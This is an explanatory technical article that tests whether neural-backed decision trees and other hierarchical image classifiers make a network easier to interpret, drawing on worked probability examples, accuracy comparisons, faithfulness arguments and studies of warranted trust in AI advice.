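# Whether splitting a classification into intermediate decisions makes a neural network easier to interpret

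## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as cat, dog, car or truck. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. They are usually flat classifiers, which give every category a probability in one step and choose the most probable one as the label. A hierarchical classifier places the same categories at the ends of a branching tree and reaches the label through a series of intermediate decisions. It might first decide between animal and vehicle, then between cat and dog, giving each branch a probability. Supporters of hierarchical classifiers argue that these decisions let a person see where the network was unsure or went wrong, which gives people better reasons to trust it.

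### One picture, two classifiers

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, show what their hierarchical classifier outputs for a photograph of a cat. A flat classifier that gets the picture right outputs "cat", and the user can also look up the probability it gave each category. The tree outputs "cat" with the four decisions that led to it and their probabilities: animal (99.47%), chordate (roughly, a vertebrate; 99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%). Multiplying the four gives the path probability of "cat", about 98.0%. The user gets the same answer from both classifiers, but the tree also shows that no decision along the way was close.

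The gain is small for an easy picture. A blurred picture better illustrates what the tree could add, and a made-up example with four categories is enough to introduce the terms.

A neural network works in layers. All of them except the last form the backbone, which turns the picture into features, a list of numbers that summarise its content. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per category, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of category i. Suppose the blurred picture produces these scores:

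| Category | Logit | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 52.7% |
| Dog | 1.8 | 43.1% |
| Car | −1.0 | 2.6% |
| Truck | −1.5 | 1.6% |

The flat classifier gives "cat" a probability of 52.7%, so a user can tell that the answer is uncertain. With four categories, the user can also easily see why, because "dog" is a close second. The reason is much harder to see with the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

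The four categories can also be arranged in a tree, where each point is called a node. The root, at the top, splits animals from vehicles. The two nodes below it split cats from dogs and cars from trucks. The four categories are the leaves, where no choice remains. If the branch probabilities match the table, the root gives "animal" 95.8% and the node below gives "cat" 55.0%. The product is the same 52.7%, but the user can now see that the doubt is almost entirely between cat and dog.

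Entropy measures this doubt. For a node with branch probabilities pᵢ, it is H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when one branch has all the probability, and at a node with two branches it reaches its maximum of one bit when both are equally likely. In the example, the root has an entropy of 0.25 bits and the cat-or-dog node has 0.99. The flat distribution over all four categories has an entropy of 1.24 bits, which equals the sum of the tree's node entropies when each is weighted by the probability of reaching that node.

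Anyone who has the table in the example can work out the tree's figures by addition, since 52.7 and 43.1 make 95.8. A flat classifier and a list of which categories are animals would produce the same display. The display alone is therefore no evidence that the network computed "animal" as a step toward "cat".

Wan and colleagues contrast the tree with a more common kind of explanation, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the prediction. They object that such a map shows where in the image the evidence was but not how the network used it. In their example, the network predicts "eared grebe" in one case and "horned grebe" in another. One of the predictions is wrong, but the two maps look almost the same.

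### Four claims in one

Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* that a hierarchical classifier breaks the problem into simpler tasks, and that its confidence at each intermediate decision shows where it becomes uncertain. They say that seeing this can improve people's trust in the classifier, and conclude that such classifiers "may greatly improve" interpretability.

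The "may" is justified. Their own experiments tested out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, such as a bird of a species that the network never saw, and involved no human users. For their claims about mistakes, ambiguous labels and trust, they cite *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), the technical paper on the classifier that labelled the cat. The idea behind their own method is that a correct general answer ("bird") does more for a user's confidence than a wrong specific one, and they present even this as an intuition.

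A recent paper, *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), applies the claim to a robot that talks with groups of people. The robot's software decides in stages whether to address one person or everybody, whether to open a topic or respond, and what sort of remark to make. In an online study with 20 participants, people preferred the explanations derived from the staged model and rated them more helpful than those derived from a flat one.

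Taken whole, the claim is hard to test, because it contains four claims that can fail separately:

1. The steps belong to the computation. The prediction really depends on the intermediate decisions that the user sees, which makes the explanation faithful: it describes the computation that produced the prediction.
2. The steps mean what their labels say. A node called "animal" responds to animals in general, and not to fur or to grass in the background.
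3. The steps locate uncertainty and error. High entropy at a node marks the choice that is in doubt, and when the final label is wrong, the path shows where it went wrong.
4. People use the steps to judge predictions better, accepting more of the right ones or rejecting more of the wrong ones.

In the robot study, Nigro and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to the neural network's predictions and took their explanations from the tree, not directly from the network. The staged network does have stages of its own, but the participants were judging explanations from the tree, and could have found them helpful whether or not those explanations matched what the network computes.

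An intermediate step could be a genuine part of the network's computation and still have a misleading name. Wan and colleagues build their tree from the weights of a trained network and name the nodes afterwards with WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns. A node whose leaves are cat and dog gets the name of their nearest shared ancestor in WordNet, "mammal". But a trained network may group things by shape or setting. For example, it may group a fish with a boat because both appear in water. WordNet has no noun for that grouping, and Wan and colleagues report many like it in their trees.

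A step can be genuine and accurately named but still not be useful. A network can be wrong with 99% confidence at every node, and then the path shows no sign of the error. Even when the path does reveal the weak step, it doesn't help a user who reads three plausible names in a row and takes them as a reason to believe the fourth.

### A definition of interpretability

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has no universally accepted definition. They call a model interpretable if a person can validate its prediction and determine when it has made a sizable mistake, a definition they credit to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). They chose it because it bears on benefits they could evaluate, debugging and trust. It suits that purpose well because it defines interpretability by what people can do, so an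 experimenter can show them a mix of right and wrong predictions and count how many of the wrong ones they catch.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the source of the adopted definition, treat interpretability as a latent property that can be measured only through its effects. They measure three effects: how well people can guess what the model will predict, how closely they follow it when doing so is beneficial, and how well they detect a sizable mistake. The adopted definition keeps only the detection of mistakes. This matters because a model can do better on one measure without doing better on the others. In some of their experiments on apartment prices, people found a simple, transparent model easier to predict but corrected its large errors less.

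The definition also leaves out faithfulness. A path the model never followed would still pass the test if it happened to look odd whenever the model made a mistake. Success at catching mistakes therefore supports the claim about people, but gives little evidence about whether the model used those steps.

### Preference, agreement and warranted trust

Papers on explanations often use "trust" for something narrower, such as whether a participant prefers one explanation to another or agrees with the model, meaning that they give the same answer as it does. Warranted trust, by contrast, means that the participant relies on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

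Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, people accept 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 80% of each. Agreement has risen by 20 percentage points, and a survey would probably show that trust has improved, but people are no better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

This is misleading because their accuracy improves as well. Before, they get 55 questions right by accepting 45 of the model's correct answers and overruling 10 of its wrong ones. Afterwards they get 65 right by accepting 60 correct answers and overruling 5 wrong ones. The whole gain comes from following a mostly reliable model more often. If the model had been right on only 25 of the 100 questions, the same shift would have reduced their correct answers from 45 to 35.

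Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found nearly this pattern among 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data. Seeing the separate verdicts raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, and the share of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment split the answer by source of information and not by a tree of classes, so it cannot settle whether the same is true of hierarchical classifiers. It does show that breaking an answer into parts can make it more persuasive without making its errors easier to see.

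In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 48% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They still switched 34% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The 14-point gap shows a modest degree of warranted trust.

In one survey by Wan and colleagues, 52% of responses agreed with the tree's prediction, although only 30% of its predictions were right. The researchers interpreted this as an improvement in trust, but without separate figures for right and wrong predictions, the result could equally indicate overtrust.

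*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter standard, under which trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. People who trust a system for its polished interface would still trust it if its model got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise states that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the quality of the model, and measuring it again. Simply asking people whether they trust a model cannot show whether their trust is warranted. The question of trust does not arise when people have nothing at stake or can see the answer for themselves.

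Requiring that people rely more on right answers than on wrong ones is weaker than requiring a causal link. An ordinary experiment can check whether they do, but few experiments do so. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reserve "trust" for an attitude and "reliance" for behaviour, and call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The studies they dropped included several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer.

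## How a trained network is turned into a decision tree

The classifier that labelled the cat is a neural-backed decision tree, or NBDT. Wan and colleagues start with a trained flat classifier. They change how its last layer turns features into a label, then retrain the network to suit the change, keeping the same architecture and adding no parameters. Without the retraining, the tree loses up to 19 percentage points of accuracy.

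### Building the tree from the last layer

The last layer of a flat classifier holds a list of numbers, the weight vector wₖ, for each category k. To score a picture for a category, the network multiplies each number in the picture's list of features, x, by the matching weight and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product ⟨wₖ, x⟩, is the category's score, or logit, apart from a constant that many networks add.

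Two categories whose weight vectors point in nearly the same direction get similar logits on most pictures, so the network easily confuses them. The construction relies on this fact, and has three steps:

1. Divide each weight vector by its length, giving wₖ/‖wₖ‖, so that only its direction counts.
2. Treat every category as a group of its own, merge the two most similar groups, and repeat until one group is left. This procedure is agglomerative clustering. The record of the merges is the induced hierarchy, a tree with two branches at every node. Ten categories take nine merges, so they give nine inner nodes.
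3. Give each inner node i the average of the original weight vectors of its leaves: nᵢ = (1/|L(i)|) Σ wₖ, where L(i) is the set of leaves below the node and the sum runs over them.

People could also supply the tree themselves, for example by taking it from WordNet. Wan and colleagues object that WordNet groups things by concept rather than appearance. It places birds closer to cats than to planes, although birds and planes both appear against the sky in photographs.

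### From logits to a label

At each inner node, a softmax over the node's children gives the branch probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(⟨nⱼ, x⟩) / Σ exp(⟨n_c, x⟩)

Here j is one child of node i, and the sum runs over all its children c. Multiplying these down the path gives the path probability of category k:

p(k) = Π p(next node on the path | i)

The inner product with an average equals the average of the inner products, so the score of an inner node is the mean logit of its leaves. Wan and colleagues use this shortcut in their software, which computes every decision in the tree from the flat classifier's logits alone.

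Suppose the network outputs logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog, 0.0 for car and −1.0 for plane for a picture, and the tree first separates animals from vehicles. The animal node's score is (2.0 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9 and the vehicle node's score is (0.0 − 1.0)/2 = −0.5. The softmax of these two scores gives "animal" a probability of 0.917. At the next node, the softmax of 2.0 and 1.8 gives "cat" a probability of 0.550. The path probability of "cat" is 0.917 × 0.550 = 0.504.

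| Category | Logit | Flat classifier | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| Dog | 1.8 | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| Car | 0.0 | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Plane | −1.0 | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The two sets of probabilities are close but not equal. Adding the flat probabilities of cat and dog gives "animal" 90.8%, while the tree gives it 91.7%. They differ because an NBDT averages logits, whereas regrouping the flat classifier's output would add probabilities.

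The difference can change the label. Another invented picture has logits of 3.0 for cat, −1.0 for dog, 2.0 for car and 1.5 for plane. The flat classifier labels it "cat", with a probability of 62%. In the tree, the low score for dog lowers the animal node's score to 1.0, while the vehicle node scores 1.75. The tree therefore assigns 42% to "car" and 32% to "cat", and labels the picture "car".

An average represents a group of categories well only if they get similar scores. Clustering the weight vectors makes this more likely because it puts categories with similar weights under the same node. A tree that takes its groups from a dictionary can put categories with very different weights together.

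### Training the network to suit the tree

Ordinary training teaches a network to separate individual categories, but not to separate the average of the animal categories from the average of the vehicle categories. As a result, the upper nodes of the tree can be poor classifiers even when the flat network is a good one.

Wan and colleagues correct this with a second term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual loss for a picture of category k is the cross-entropy, −log p(k), which is large when the network gives the true category a low probability. Their version applies it twice:

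L = β · [−log p_flat(k)] + ω · [−log p_tree(k)]

The first term uses the flat classifier's probability, and the second, called the tree supervision loss, uses the path probability. The weights on these terms, β and ω, change during training. Early on, the weight vectors are close to meaningless and the tree term slows learning, so ω starts at zero and grows steadily while β falls. The final value of ω is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 0.5 for the smaller datasets and 5 for the larger ones, while the appendix gives 1 and 10.

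The older way to train such a tree is hierarchical softmax, which gives each inner node on the path to the correct class a separate loss. For a picture of a cat, the root incurs a loss if it assigns too little probability to "animal", and the animal node incurs another if it assigns too little to "cat". Wan and colleagues tested a version that divides the sum of these losses by the number of inner nodes in the tree.

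They report that their tree supervision loss works better than hierarchical softmax, and say this is because it gives extra weight to decisions near the root. The formulas do not support this explanation. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the tree supervision loss also splits into one term per node on the true path, all with equal weight. In the cat example, −ln 0.504 = 0.685, which is the root's 0.087 plus the animal node's 0.598. The hierarchical softmax loss is the same 0.685 divided by three, the number of inner nodes. When each picture has one true label, the two losses differ only by the constant factor N, the number of inner nodes.

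The measured difference must then come from the strength and schedule of each loss, or from some detail of the code. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the tree reaches 77.09% accuracy with the tree supervision loss and 74.09% with hierarchical softmax. But the higher figure depends on increasing the tree supervision loss's weight during training. With a constant weight, the tree reaches 74.92%, and the lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8.

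The relative strength of the two losses may explain more of the gap. Wan and colleagues gave hierarchical softmax ten times the weight, but its formula divides by the number of inner nodes, which is 99 on CIFAR100. If the code follows the formulas, hierarchical softmax trained there at about a tenth of the strength of the other loss. Strength cannot explain the whole gap, because 0.8 points remain on CIFAR10, where there are nine inner nodes and the two strengths nearly match. The experiment supports the training recipe as a whole, but it is little evidence on whether a loss over whole paths is better in principle than a loss at each node.

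The retraining also affects what the tree can explain. Wan and colleagues trained a new network from scratch with the tree loss where they could reproduce the flat network's accuracy, and fine-tuned an existing network only where they could not. So the original network often contributes only the shape of the tree, and the path describes the new network's decisions. A hospital that wanted to understand a classifier already in use would get a path from a different classifier.

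### Recovering from an early mistake

The finished tree can assign a label in two ways. Hard inference follows the most likely branch at each node and never goes back. Soft inference computes the path probability of every leaf and chooses the leaf with the highest probability.

Hard and soft inference can disagree when an early decision is close. Suppose a picture of a car gives "animal" 0.52 and "vehicle" 0.48 at the root. The cat branch below "animal" gets 0.55, and the car branch below "vehicle" gets 0.95. Hard inference follows the "animal" branch and ends at "cat", whose path probability is 0.52 × 0.55 = 0.286. Soft inference also computes the path probability for "car", which is 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456, and correctly selects "car" because its probability is higher.

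Soft inference can correct an early mistake only if the mistaken node gave the wrong branch a low enough probability. With the lower branches as they are, the prediction is "car" as long as the root gives "animal" a probability below about 63%.

In an NBDT, the branch probabilities determine the logits up to an added constant. In this example, the logits are about 0.18 for cat, −0.02 for dog, 1.47 for car and −1.47 for plane. A flat classifier with those logits would have answered "car" with 64% probability, so soft inference only recovers the flat classifier's answer here. The mistake at the root came from averaging, because the very low score for plane cancelled the high score for car.

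Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of neural networks and decision trees, describe the weakness of hard inference as "zero-tolerance of mistakes". They say soft membership, where every input contributes to every leaf, removes this weakness. *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* examines training a soft tree and then forcing it to make hard choices. This conversion often loses the soft tree's good performance, partly because a soft tree with a lower loss does not reliably become a hard tree with a lower loss. Simple remedies from the literature recover only part of the lost performance.

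NBDTs show the same pattern. With WideResNet28x10, a large image network, soft and hard inference both reach 97.55% accuracy on CIFAR10. On CIFAR100, soft inference reaches 82.97% and hard inference 82.21%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, the figures are 67.72% and 64.39%. More categories mean more decisions in the tree, and hard inference is correct only if every decision on the path is correct.

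This result is awkward for interpretability. Hard inference reaches its label through a series of decisions, but soft inference weighs all the leaves at once and then shows the user the path to the highest-scoring leaf. In the car example, the user would see "vehicle (48%), car (95%)", even though the root ranked "vehicle" second. An attentive user would learn something from the 48%, but the network did not get to "car" by first deciding on "vehicle".

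### What the tree costs in accuracy

Wan and colleagues compared soft inference on their trees with flat networks that had the same backbone. For some of the networks, they also trained with the tree loss but took the label from the flat output instead of the tree.

| Dataset | Backbone | Flat network | NBDT | Trained with the tree loss, flat output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% | not reported |
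| CIFAR10 | WideResNet28x10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | not reported |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 76.96% |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet28x10 | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.87% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 66.55% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet28x10 | 67.65% | 67.72% | 68.51% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | not reported |

The tree is about as accurate as the plain flat network. It gains about a point on CIFAR100, loses 0.63 points on ImageNet, and otherwise stays within 0.15 points. Several of these differences are too small to interpret. On the page for their software package, *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues warn that accuracies on the smaller datasets may change by 0.1 to 0.2 points because they retrained the models. The paper also gives a second accuracy for the ResNet18 tree on TinyImageNet, 63.77%, which would turn a gain of 0.10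 points into a loss of 0.36.

The last column is a fairer test of how much accuracy the tree loses, because both figures come from networks trained with the extra loss. On CIFAR100, the tree and the flat output are level. On TinyImageNet, the tree is 0.8 points behind with the larger backbone and 2.3 points behind with the smaller one. Somebody who cares only about accuracy should therefore train with the extra loss but use the flat output to classify. The comparison is missing for ImageNet, where the tree has the most decisions to get right.

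The NBDT beats the strongest earlier tree-based classifier on ImageNet by 15 points, but this comparison also needs care because the earlier classifier used AlexNet, a much older backbone whose flat accuracy was only 56.55%.

Wan and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using ResNet18 throughout:

| Version | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
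| NBDT as proposed | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| WordNet tree in place of the induced hierarchy | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Classic decision tree on the features | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Hierarchical softmax in place of the tree supervision loss | 93.97% | 74.09% | 61.12% |
| No tree loss at all | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Hard inference in place of soft | 94.50% | 74.29% | 61.60% |

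The versions perform about equally well on CIFAR10 because, with only ten categories, almost any tree works, even on a network that wasn't trained for it. On the other two datasets, leaving out the tree loss lowers accuracy the most, by 15 points on CIFAR100 and 19 on TinyImageNet. A network trained only for flat classification does not contain a good decision tree, so it has to be trained to work as one.

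The choice of hierarchy matters less, though still more than the choice between the NBDT and the flat network. The WordNet tree, which uses groups that people already have names for, is 3 points less accurate than the induced hierarchy on CIFAR100 and 4 points less accurate on TinyImageNet. Anyone who wants the tree as an explanation therefore faces a tradeoff, because the nodes of the more accurate tree may lack an obvious meaning.

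The classic decision tree does much worse. It chooses each split to maximize information gain, the reduction in the entropy of the training labels. Wan and colleagues blame overfitting, in which the tree fits accidents of the training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. But this tree also uses different decision rules, so the hierarchy alone does not explain its 13-point deficit on CIFAR100. The WordNet comparison isolates the effect of the hierarchy better. A random tree would have helped show how much of the accuracy depends on sensible groups and how much on the extra training. The software package can generate one, but the published comparison of hierarchies leaves it out.

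Wan and colleagues also tried building the hierarchy partway through training and updating it as the weights changed, to avoid needing a fully trained network first. The best tree reached 76.04% accuracy on CIFAR100, slightly above the flat network but a point below the standard method.

### Later work

All these results are from 2020 and 2021, and there seems to be no published test of the same conversion on a current backbone. Researchers still use parts of the method. *HCL-FF* (2026) builds an induced hierarchy by clustering the weights of a classifier on top of a frozen backbone. The tree then supervises a network that learns by the Forward-Forward algorithm, an alternative to the standard training method. The path through the tree is not used to explain the network's decisions.

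*Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026) builds trees for a shorthand found in medieval manuscripts by clustering similar visual features. It uses four backbones, including newer designs such as ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The trees differ from each other and look quite unlike the reference tree, which follows a historical glossary. The top level has 108 groups with ResNet18 and 40 with each of the other three backbones. The intermediate decisions a user would see therefore depend on the backbone as well as the subject.

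Related classifiers suggest that a hierarchy need not reduce accuracy much. *H²EDL* (2026) presents a hierarchical method that is indistinguishable in accuracy from a flat classifier on photographs of aircraft. Its mistakes are milder, since 46.2% of its wrong answers still name the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for the flat classifier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a tree of decisions about concepts and adds a loss at each node on the true path. The extra loss improves the intermediate decisions but can slightly lower overall accuracy, a result the paper compares to that of Wan and colleagues.

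Another approach uses the hierarchy during training but leaves the output flat, much like the networks in the last column of the accuracy table. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) tests a loss function that does this on aircraft, using ResNet-50, an older backbone. To evaluate the results by aircraft family, it adds up the probabilities of the aircraft models in each family and picks the family with the highest total. The new loss matches or beats the standard one in 59 of 70 families, with a mean gain of 7.21%. A user could be shown the family probabilities as an intermediate decision, although the network doesn't decide on a family before choosing a label.

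Results are much worse for general-purpose models that follow a tree by answering questions. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. A language model drafted a decision tree for each of four datasets, and a person corrected it. At each node, the vision-language model was given the image and one question. Its answer selected the next node, and it could not return to an earlier one. The researchers compared this with giving the model the list of categories and asking it to choose one.

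The tree did worse than direct prompting in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 3.9 and 65.1 points. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR10 and from 91.5% to 34.6% on handwritten digits. When the prompts also included descriptions of the categories and the picture, the tree did better than direct prompting in two of the 12 combinations, both on traffic signs.

Part of the problem was the questions, which the models answered more accurately from a category's name than from its picture, by 9.5 points for GPT-4o and 13.8 for Qwen-VL Max. For example, a model may give the correct number of loops in an 8 but miscount them in a handwritten one. Some replies also matched none of the permitted answers, so the path through the tree ended early.

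These trees differ from an NBDT in almost every respect that mattered in the earlier experiments. The models weren't trained for the tree, the groups came from language rather than the models' own weights, and inference was hard. GPT-4o was also well behind the best models by October 2026, so the size of the loss may not carry over to newer ones. Mesabah and colleagues also tried a less strict use of the same hierarchies with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They used CHiLS, an earlier method by other researchers, which treats the branches at the root as broad categories and doesn't involve a sequence of questions. Compared with flat scoring by CLIP, this gained 0.9 points on traffic signs but lost 2.7 on everyday objects and about 10 on both CIFAR10 and the digits.

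## Whether the intermediate decisions are the network's own

An NBDT presents its decisions as a sequence, such as "animal" and then "cat", but the network does not compute them one after another. The backbone first turns the picture into a list of features, and every node in the tree then uses that same list.

### All the decisions happen in the last layer

The software of Wan and colleagues scores an inner node, such as "animal" or "vehicle", by averaging the logits of the categories below it, so it has to compute those logits first. The user reads the root's decision first, but the software can compute it only last, because the root needs the logits of all the categories, while a node just above two leaves needs only two. The software could instead average the weight vectors in advance and score "animal" directly from the features, with the same result. Either way, the network does not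 first establish that the picture shows an animal and then look for a cat.

The nodes of an NBDT also pass no information to each other, so the root's result doesn't change what the lower nodes measure. In the example with logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.8 for dog, the lower node gives "cat" 55.0% because the logits differ by 0.2. It would give the same 55.0% if the root had given "animal" 1%. A birdwatcher with a field guide, by contrast, checks different marks after deciding that a bird is a duck.

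The root affects how the results combine. Under hard inference, it selects which lower node's result is used. Under soft inference, it scales the probability of every leaf below it. Overwriting the root's output could change the label, so the decision has a causal role. But it affects only the final arithmetic, and under soft inference the label also depends on all the paths that the user doesn't see.

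ResNet18 has 18 layers with weights, and the tree replaces only the last. A path that begins "animal (99%)" does not show whether the other 17 layers detected fur, eyes or grass. This limitation is common. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the NBDT, observe that most research concentrates on the classifier and the features it receives. They describe work on the backbone as still early and mostly about its top layers.

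### Any flat output can be shown as a tree

As the blurred picture showed, a flat classifier's output can take the form of a path too. By the chain rule of probability,

p(cat) = p(animal) × p(cat | animal)

where p(animal) is the sum of the flat probabilities of all the animals, and p(cat | animal) is the probability of "cat" divided by that sum. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, point out that every tree gives exactly one such factorisation of a flat output.

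The chain rule works for absurd trees as well. For the picture with logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.8 for dog, suppose the first decision separates cats and planes from dogs and cars:

| Source of the path | First decision | Second decision | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat output, animals against vehicles | Animal, 90.8% | Cat, 55.0% | 49.9% |
| Flat output, cats and planes against dogs and cars | Cat or plane, 52.4% | Cat, 95.3% | 49.9% |
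| NBDT, animals against vehicles | Animal, 91.7% | Cat, 55.0% | 50.4% |

The first two rows describe the same network classifying the same picture, but the uncertainty appears at the second decision in one row and at the first in the other. Where it appears depends partly on the tree, which somebody chose.

Ordinary training includes a loss for every decision in every such tree. The flat loss splits along a path just as the tree loss does. For the cat picture, the flat loss of 0.695 is the sum of 0.097 for "animal" and 0.598 for "cat". Bertinetto and colleagues note that, in general, a loss that adds up the terms along the path is the standard cross-entropy if all the terms have equal weight.

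Valmadre (2022) notes in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* that a tree with separate scores at each node has no more freedom than a flat softmax. A two-way tree over ten categories has nine inner nodes, and each contributes one free number, the difference between its two scores. A flat softmax over the same categories also has nine free numbers, because adding a constant to all ten logits doesn't change the probabilities.

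Valmadre used ImageNet and photographs of 10,000 species to train both a flat classifier and one that makes intermediate decisions. The flat classifier, whose probabilities for narrow categories were summed to get those for broad ones, was more accurate even on the broad categories. Training on the narrow categories and summing also gave better broad labels than training directly on the broad categories. He suggests that a broad category can be so diverse that a collection of separate detectors learns it better than one detector. If so, a network can be good at telling animals from vehicles without having a distinct step for it.

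### What training with the tree loss changes

Wan and colleagues reply that their tree loss forces the network to learn high-level concepts. The formulas partly support this, as the invented cat picture shows. The tree labelled it "car" because the picture had a low score for dog.

Ordinary training lowers the dog score on every picture of a cat, because "dog" is a wrong answer. Training with the tree loss raises the dog score on this picture. A small increase δ in the dog logit lowers the loss at the root by 0.34δ, because it raises the average for animals, and adds only 0.02δ to the loss at the cat-or-dog node. The tree loss therefore changes what the network computes, which regrouping the output of a flat classifier could not do.

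Once the network is retrained, the path through the tree describes the retrained network and not the original. Without retraining, the ResNet18 tree was less accurate than the flat network on CIFAR100, by 14 points with soft inference and 18 with hard inference. So on at least 14% of the test pictures, the flat network was right and the tree was wrong, which means the path led to a label that the original network did not give.

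The gap comes from the averaging and doesn't show that the original network lacked information about groups. A chain-rule tree on the same network would give every leaf its flat probability, so soft inference would lose no accuracy. Someone who wants to explain an existing network can therefore use the chain-rule tree, which matches the network's output exactly but only rearranges it, or the NBDT, which uses a different rule and works well only after retraining.

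Accuracy does not measure how closely the retrained network resembles the old one. *Cause and Effect* (2021) fits decision trees about concepts to an existing network and scores them against the network's outputs, not the true labels. Wan and colleagues instead report accuracy against the true labels, which is 75.92% for the flat ResNet18 and 77.09% for the NBDT. Two classifiers with those accuracies could disagree on as few as 1.2% of pictures or as many as 47%.

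### Whether the backbone goes from general to specific

The tree would describe more than the last layer if the backbone distinguished broad categories in its early layers and narrow ones in later layers. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) looked for this pattern in networks trained on ImageNet in *Hypernym Bias*. They sorted the thousand categories into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and for comparison into three random groups of the same sizes.

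Networks learn broad distinctions first. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the three meaningful groups after 6 epochs (passes through the training pictures), but needed 64 epochs for the random groups. However, a network that learns broad distinctions before fine ones could still make both at the same depth once trained.

To check how deep in the network categories become recognisable, Malashin and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a category from the output of a single layer. Higher layers gave better results for both broad and narrow categories. No intermediate layer identified the broad categories about as well as the top of the network did in any experiment. The researchers concluded that their results did not support the possibility that early layers already contain enough information to recognise broad categories.

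*From Colors to Classes* (2025) examines vision transformers, a newer type of backbone, and finds that units in early layers react mainly to simple images and units in later layers to more complex ones. This progression from simple to complex differs from a progression from general to specific. "Animal" is a more general category than "tabby cat", but it covers fish, birds and insects, and no simple colour or texture identifies them all.

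Designers can train a network to make broad decisions in its early layers. In *HCL-FF*, early layers learn to separate a few large groups and later layers learn finer ones, with accuracy on the finer groups rising with depth. Two competing methods make every layer attempt the full classification, and their early layers do worse than HCL-FF's on the large groups. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) similarly trains a network to learn attributes at different depths, separating those that many categories share from more specific ones. In such networks, unlike in an NBDT, "first" and "then" refer to the order of computation.

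### Whether the weights contain a hierarchy

Even if the backbone doesn't classify in stages, its final features may still reflect which categories belong together. A neural-backed decision tree depends on this, because its hierarchy groups categories with similar weight vectors.

Long training can erase those similarities. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after a network gets almost every training picture right, the features of each category bunch around their average, and the weight vectors line up with these averages. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) explains that the averages also move toward having the same angle between every pair. With 100 categories that angle is about 90.6 degrees, for cat and dog as well as for cat and truck. Clustering would then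 have no basis for merging one pair before another, and the tree would depend on small irregularities.

Malashin and colleagues observed part of this process by comparing the distances between categories in a network's features with the distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined.

The collapse is rarely complete. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged unrelated CIFAR10 categories, such as planes and dogs, and trained networks on the merged labels. Full collapse would have made planes and dogs indistinguishable in the last layer. The features did draw together, but they kept traces of the original categories, even though the training labels did not distinguish them.

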